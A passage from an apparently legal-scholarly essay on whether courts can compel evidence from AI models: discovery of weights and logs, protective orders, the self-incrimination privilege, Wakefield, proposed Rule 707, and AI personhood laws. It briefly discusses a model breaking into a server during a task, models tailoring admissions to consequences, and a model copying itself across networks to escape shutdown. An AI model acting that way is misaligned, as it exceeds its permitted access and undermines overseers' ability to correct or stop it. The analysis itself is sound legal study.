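Access can also fail after a developer agrees to it. When The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI gave their lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. The newspapers had put in more than 150 hours of work when the programs and search results on one machine were deleted. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machines. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit nearly 500 million facts, by OpenAI's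 count. The court eventually decided that OpenAI would search its data for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles.

Other evidence may never have been saved. The AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk uses of AI, and the organisations using those systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. But an amendment postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*. Until then, a claimant has to hope the developer kept its logs for other reasons, or demand early that it preserve them.

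### Trade secrets and protective orders

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A leading developer's weights and training methods would easily qualify. Trade secret status rarely lets a company refuse disclosure outright, because a judge can weigh the possible harm from disclosure against the other side's need for the information and issue a protective order.

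A protective order limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. It might allow only outside lawyers and named experts to study a model, on an offline computer in the developer's office. They could use their findings in the lawsuit but could not copy the weights or tell a competitor about them. Anyone who broke the order would risk being held in contempt of court.

Trade secret law and the privilege against self-incrimination protect against different things. A developer's trade secrets are safe if nobody outside the case learns them, even if the secrets prove that the developer was at fault. Somebody who invokes the privilege objects to the state using the evidence against them, which the state can still do if the evidence is kept confidential. A protective order would therefore do little for a developer that is more worried about being convicted than about competitors learning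 its secrets.

The EU rules work similarly. A developer cannot refuse the Commission access to protect business secrets, but the rules restrict what the Commission may then show to others. If its file on OpenAI contained Hugging Face's secrets, selected outside lawyers and experts working for OpenAI could normally read them, but OpenAI's employees could not.

Confidentiality rules protect weights less well, because a court can punish a leak but cannot undo it. Cen and colleagues suggest looking for other kinds of access that serve the same purpose. In the hypothetical case, the developer could keep its weights and replay the session in front of the victim's expert, who would receive only the activations. With that option available, the developer could reasonably withhold the weights but not refuse all inspection of the model.

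Such substitutes must still let the expert check the developer's work. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studied prediction models of the kind used to assess loan applicants and showed that a company could train many equally accurate models, then present the one that gave the answer it wanted. An auditor with that model's code and training data would not notice, because nothing in them would be false. The auditor would also need the company's plan for choosing a model, written in advance.

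A developer could do the same with probes by training twenty and showing the court only the one that gives the lowest score for "the server was real". A judge who accepts a probe's output in place of the weights should therefore make both sides agree on the training examples, the layer and the threshold before anyone runs the probe on data from the night of the break-in.

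## Which reasons for the privilege apply to a model that is not a person

Judges rarely have to ask what the privilege against self-incrimination is for, because whoever claims it is nearly always human. If its purposes also apply to an AI model, there might be a case for protecting the model's hidden states for the model's own sake. Otherwise, an order to reveal those states can infringe only the rights of the people around the model.

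The best-known list of purposes comes from a dispute about the docks. A commission was investigating a work stoppage at the piers in Hoboken, New Jersey, and summoned witnesses to a hearing. New Jersey and New York gave them immunity, but they still refused to answer, because federal prosecutors could have used what they said. In *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could compel such answers only if federal prosecutors could use neither the testimony nor evidence found through it. To reach that result, Justice Arthur Goldberg set out what the privilege is meant to achieve. His main reasons were:

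- sparing suspects "the cruel trilemma of self-accusation, perjury or contempt"
- respect for the human personality and for a private life
- a fair balance between the state and the individual, in which the government has to prove its case without the individual's help
- distrust of statements people make against themselves, and fear that officials will obtain them through abuse

Goldberg's list of reasons does not define how far the privilege extends. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to apply the privilege to a man who feared prosecution abroad, although several of the reasons applied to him. But if none of them applied to a model, there would be little basis for a privilege for models.

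### Confession, perjury or contempt

The witnesses in *Murphy* could confess, lie under oath and risk prosecution for perjury, or refuse to answer and risk jail for contempt. The choice is cruel because a witness suffers whichever option he takes.

Today a model takes no oath, and no court can jail it or convict it on its confession. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its break-in, no answer could have changed the model's legal position. If the model had refused to answer, the researchers could have reworded the question or written the opening of the answer themselves.

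A developer might retrain or withdraw a model that admits to misconduct, and that prospect might affect what the model writes. Anthropic got more acknowledgements of harm when the question came as a private note. But a model's output can depend on the likely consequences without those consequences being bad for the model. The trilemma of self-accusation, perjury or contempt is a hardship only for a being that can be better or worse off.

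An engineer under suspicion can face the trilemma of accusing herself, lying under oath or being held in contempt. If investigators question the model instead, they spare her that choice, but they can also learn what she refused to tell them. Her privilege does not prevent this, just as it does not prevent them from asking her colleagues what she did.

### Dignity and a private mind

Goldberg wrote of each person's right to "a private enclave where he may lead a private life". People may be tempted to apply this reason to models because reading activations looks much like reading a mind.

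Reading a person's mind and reading a model's internals are more alike in method than in the harm they could do. Someone whose thoughts the state could read would lose the only place where they can consider an idea, perhaps a shameful one, and reject it without anyone knowing. A developer can already record every number its model computes, but this would intrude on the model only if being unobserved mattered to it. The argument from dignity, like the trilemma, therefore applies only to a being with interests, and nobody has shown that current models have any.

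People can still lose privacy when investigators read a model's activations, because the activations may reveal what a customer wrote. That is a reason to limit the search, but it would apply equally if ordinary software had processed the customer's messages.

### The government's burden

Goldberg also quoted a leading evidence treatise, which says the government should leave people alone until it has good cause to disturb them, and should then "shoulder the entire load". Whether this reason applies depends on who is facing the state, so it can matter even if the model has no interests.

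Suppose the police suspect that a programmer working alone told her own AI agent to break into a server. A judge orders her to start the agent, find the relevant session and ask the agent what she wanted. She would be building the case against herself, even though the agent produced the words. The privilege ought to protect her from this, and in Belgium a suspect's exemption from the duty to cooperate probably would.

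Her argument is much weaker if the police seize her computer under a warrant and run the agent themselves, because they have shown good cause and are doing the work. She could reply that an agent that has managed her affairs for a year holds more information about her than any filing cabinet, and can't be loyal to her. But a court could also summon a human assistant who had seen as much. A judge can address the amount of detail by limiting the warrant to certain dates or subjects, whereas a privilege could block the search completely.

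Large developers can rely even less on the balance between state and individual as a reason for the privilege, because they often understand their models far better than prosecutors do and most courts give companies a narrow privilege or none. This reason mainly supports protecting engineers and lone programmers from having to do the investigators' work.

### False statements under pressure

People sometimes confess falsely because they are frightened or exhausted, or because they want the questioning to stop. In *AuditBench*, some models made false admissions after researchers altered their activations, and they may have done so without feeling any of this.

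The wording of a question can also distort the answer. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) relays an example from Justice Peter Lauwers, who leads the drafting of those rules. Asking an AI to compare an employee's productivity with colleagues' gives a materially different result from asking it to compare the employee's lack of productivity. An investigator who asks a model why it ignored the signs that a server was real has the same problem, because the question assumes that the model registered those signs.

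The worry about false statements applies to a model, but it does not support giving the model a right to refuse to answer. A human suspect can stay silent to avoid making a false confession that would send him to prison. When a model produces a false statement, the customer or the developer suffers, and the model's silence could also hurt them if a true answer would have cleared them. Rules of evidence can protect them by letting them test the statement or keep it out of the trial.

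### Whether software can be a witness

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives an accused person the right to confront the witnesses against them, usually by cross-examination. In *People v Wakefield* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals had to decide whether this right covers TrueAllele, a computer program whose source code defendants in other states had also tried to obtain.

John Wakefield was on trial for murdering a man who had been strangled with a guitar amplifier cord. The state police laboratory had found mixtures of DNA at the scene. For one part of the victim's shirt collar, it calculated a probability of 1 in 1,088 that an unrelated person had contributed. The TrueAllele software, which also used weaker signals that the laboratory had disregarded, found that Wakefield was 170 quintillion times more likely to have contributed than an unrelated black person. For the cord,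 which the laboratory had not compared with his DNA because the mixture was too complex, TrueAllele's figure was 5.88 billion.

Wakefield's lawyers argued that the program had done an analyst's job, so its source code was the real witness and its inventor, Mark Perlin, was only a stand-in. The trial judge asked how anyone could cross-examine a computer program. The lawyers said they would question Perlin about the code after their experts had read it.

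The Court of Appeals accepted that TrueAllele's report was "testimonial", but held that source code is "not an entity that can be cross-examined". "Testimonial" here means that the report's main purpose was to help prosecute someone, which differs from the word's meaning under the Fifth Amendment. Cross-examination is meant to test a witness's memory and conscience while the jury watches how the witness behaves. The judges noted that people had set the program's parameters, and that Wakefield had been able to question both Perlin and the laboratory's analyst.

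By this logic, a specialist's report on a model's activations would be testimonial if she wrote it for a prosecution, so the accused could cross-examine her. The reasoning the model wrote during the break-in probably would not be testimonial, because the model wrote it to carry out the customer's task, not for a trial.

The court's description fits source code better than it fits a chatbot, which can reply to a lawyer's follow-up questions. But the model would not be under oath, a jury could not judge its demeanour, and it might answer the same question differently the next day. Being able to answer questions is not enough to make it a witness. If a model is not a witness when its output helps to convict a person, it is hard to see why it should be one when its output might incriminate the model itself.

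Judge Jenny Rivera agreed that Wakefield's conviction should stand because the other evidence was overwhelming. But she thought the trial judge should have excluded TrueAllele's results, since the code was secret and people with an interest in the program had taken part in the studies that supported it. She also noted Perlin's testimony that his team had made no effort to preserve earlier versions. A developer that deletes a model's old weights would leave a defendant in much the same position. According to a passage quoted by the New York Appellate Digest, the court has yet to decide whether a defendant may see such code under a protective order.

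### The stalled federal rule

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert witnesses' opinions to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The rule does not clearly apply when someone offers an AI system's output without an expert, for instance through a technician who ran the system but does not know how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 to cover such cases. The committee thinks the rule against second-hand statements is unlikely to help, because its remedy is cross-examination and an AI system cannot be cross-examined.

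In May 2026 the committee revised its draft so that a party offering AI output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually exclude the output unless validation studies show a low error rate. The judge should also consider whether those studies resemble the case, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system.

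A claim about what a model registered would have trouble meeting this standard, because researchers have mostly tested the interpretation tools on secrets they had planted in the models.

A model's direct answer to a question might fall outside the rule, because the draft covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. "I took the server for part of the exercise" sounds more like an ordinary witness describing what he thought at the time. A judge who saw it that way might require only the lower standard of proof for showing that an item is authentic. An answer that depends heavily on the question's wording would then face a weaker test than a carefully validated probe. Judges would do better to treat the answer as the output of a process that somebody has to validate, because the model may not be recalling anything.

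Rule 707 may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the committee decided in May not to advance it, which put it more than three years away at the earliest. The committee planned to consult technical experts in the autumn, and *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its October 15 meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI rules.

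Ontario's draft rules, which cover only civil cases, would let a judge require a party relying on AI evidence to identify the system, its training data and the prompts, and to show that the result is reliable. The party would have no automatic duty to disclose the prompts, because they can reveal a lawyer's strategy. But Lauwers told Wilbur that a judge might refuse to admit the evidence if the party withholds them. The risk of exclusion makes compulsion unnecessary when a party wants to use a model's output, but it has no effect on a developer that would prefer the court never to see that output.

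### Martin's test for a model's own privilege

The case for letting a model claim the privilege need not begin with whether it has feelings. *Legal Personhood for Digital Minds*, a series of forum posts by Stephen Martin, opens with the legal scholar John Chipman Gray's definition of a person as "a subject of legal rights and duties". Companies meet that definition without having minds of their own. In *Legal Personhood—Three Prong Bundle Theory* (2025), Martin proposes that a court should recognise a "digital mind" as a person, for the purposes of a particular right, if it meets three conditions:

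1. It can understand the right and choose to exercise it.
2. It can understand and carry out the duties that come with the right.
3. A court or the police can impose the usual consequences if it fails in those duties.

The privilege comes with duties to appear when summoned and to testify once immunity has removed the danger of prosecution, as Martin explains in *Legal Personhood—The Fifth Amendment (Part 2)*. The consequences of breaching these duties range from fines to imprisonment for contempt.

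Martin finds support in New York decisions that refused to treat a chimpanzee and an elephant as legal persons, partly because animals cannot bear duties or answer for breaking them. A current model might do better than a chimpanzee on his first two conditions, because it can explain the privilege, decline to answer, and answer when told that it has immunity. Whether it understands any of this is disputed, but Martin would require only some lawful and physically possible way for the model to come to understand the right and exercise it.

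The third condition is more demanding. A court could have a model shut down if it ran on a single server, but not if it had copied itself across a large network. Martin accepts that a model could therefore lose rights by gaining the ability to copy itself, or gain them by moving to one machine and proving that it had left no copies behind. Under Martin's test, better police technology could also increase a model's rights, whereas critics in *Minteh* feared that it would reduce a suspect's protection.

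One reader asked Martin what the person would be. Thousands of customers may be using the same weights at once, and only one of their sessions broke into the server. Punishing the weights would affect all the sessions, but the single session will probably have ended long before any trial. Martin suggests that a future model might be some combination of its weights, the text it is working with and its persona, and that each digital mind may need a unique identifier. He also concedes that a mind likely to lose its "sense of self" between learning of a duty and having to perform it would not qualify for most purposes, which seems to exclude an ordinary chat session. He thinks, with low confidence, that a model with a long enough memory might qualify for a few rights.

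Another problem is that Martin's third condition concerns what a court can do to a model, not whether the model would mind. Jail works against a witness who refuses to testify because the witness wants to get out. Switching off a model that doesn't care whether it runs is more like impounding a car. Martin's test may identify things the law could usefully treat as persons, but meeting it would not show that forcing a model to speak was cruel or degrading.

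Martin expects courts to refuse personhood if the first cases are about constitutional rights. He thinks judges or legislators would later have to retreat from that position, because otherwise nobody could sue a digital mind, enforce a contract against it or compel it to testify. If the first cases are about contracts, he expects courts to recognise a limited kind of personhood and extend it case by case.

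Courts seem likely to refuse at first, especially after *Wakefield*. The need to compel testimony is a weaker reason for them to change their minds later, because a state that wants evidence from a model can order the company that runs it to hand over the records, or obtain access and question the model without a summons. This is easier because the model is not a person.

### Welfare and the laws against AI personhood

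Some people think models may have interests. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that Anthropic describes its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain". If a model could suffer, altering its activations to extract an admission might be wrong no matter how useful the admission was, and Goldberg's fear of inhumane questioning would apply to the model.

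If a model could suffer, that would be a reason to restrict how investigators question it, but not necessarily to let it withhold evidence. The law forbids cruelty to a dog, yet a vet may examine the dog for evidence against its owner. Any being that can be harmed has a claim to decent treatment, but the privilege also protects a choice about whether to speak. Investigators could take the possibility of suffering seriously with little extra effort by replaying a saved session before they try to alter the model. This should also give them more reliable evidence.

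According to The Regulatory Review, at least nine American state legislatures have introduced or passed laws denying that AI can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted one in 2022, followed by North Dakota and Utah. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and Tennessee's legislature had passed one by late April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

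Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, according to AGORA's summary, *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* and the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems non-sentient. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

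Claggett's concern is a good reason not to give current models a privilege, because a developer could train its model to claim the privilege whenever anyone asked about the developer's conduct. But a legislature can prevent this without taking a position on sentience. Writing for News From The States, the directors of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship object that the Ohio bill would rule on a metaphysical question, whether beings made of metal and silicon can have feelings. They are right that this is a strange thing to settle by statute, since legislators can decide who may own property or sue, but their vote is not evidence about what a machine experiences.

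State laws also cannot determine who counts as a person under the Fifth Amendment, because that is a question of federal constitutional law. They would matter more for claims under state law. A later legislature could repeal them if the evidence changed.

### If a model could refuse and be punished

If a future model had interests, could decide to stay silent, and could suffer a punishment that mattered to it, it would face the trilemma of confession, perjury or contempt. Its claim to dignity would also be much stronger. It would be hard to justify denying it the privilege only because it was software.

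Some of the best current techniques for questioning models would then look like compulsion. An investigator who writes the start of a model's answer overrides its decision not to speak, and altering its activations does so more directly. Reading the activations would be a harder case. The weights and the log exist whatever the model decides, so under the European test the police could perhaps replay a session and read the activations. The model would then have a right not to speak but no protection for its thoughts, a worry Escobar Veas raised about human suspects. Judges would have to change the test or accept that the right protected almost nothing.

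The privilege would belong to the model, not its developer, just as an engineer's right to silence does not protect her employer. The developer would still have to produce its own records. If the developer retrained the model before the trial to change its answers, prosecutors could accuse the developer of witness tampering.

If a developer established its model's personhood to keep the hidden states secret, prosecutors could also give the model immunity and make it testify against the developer. They would seldom give up much by doing so, since they would usually rather convict the company. The developer would then want to cross-examine the model, and the reasoning in *Wakefield* would no longer be a good ground for refusing, because a model that could be punished for perjury would have a reason to tell the truth.
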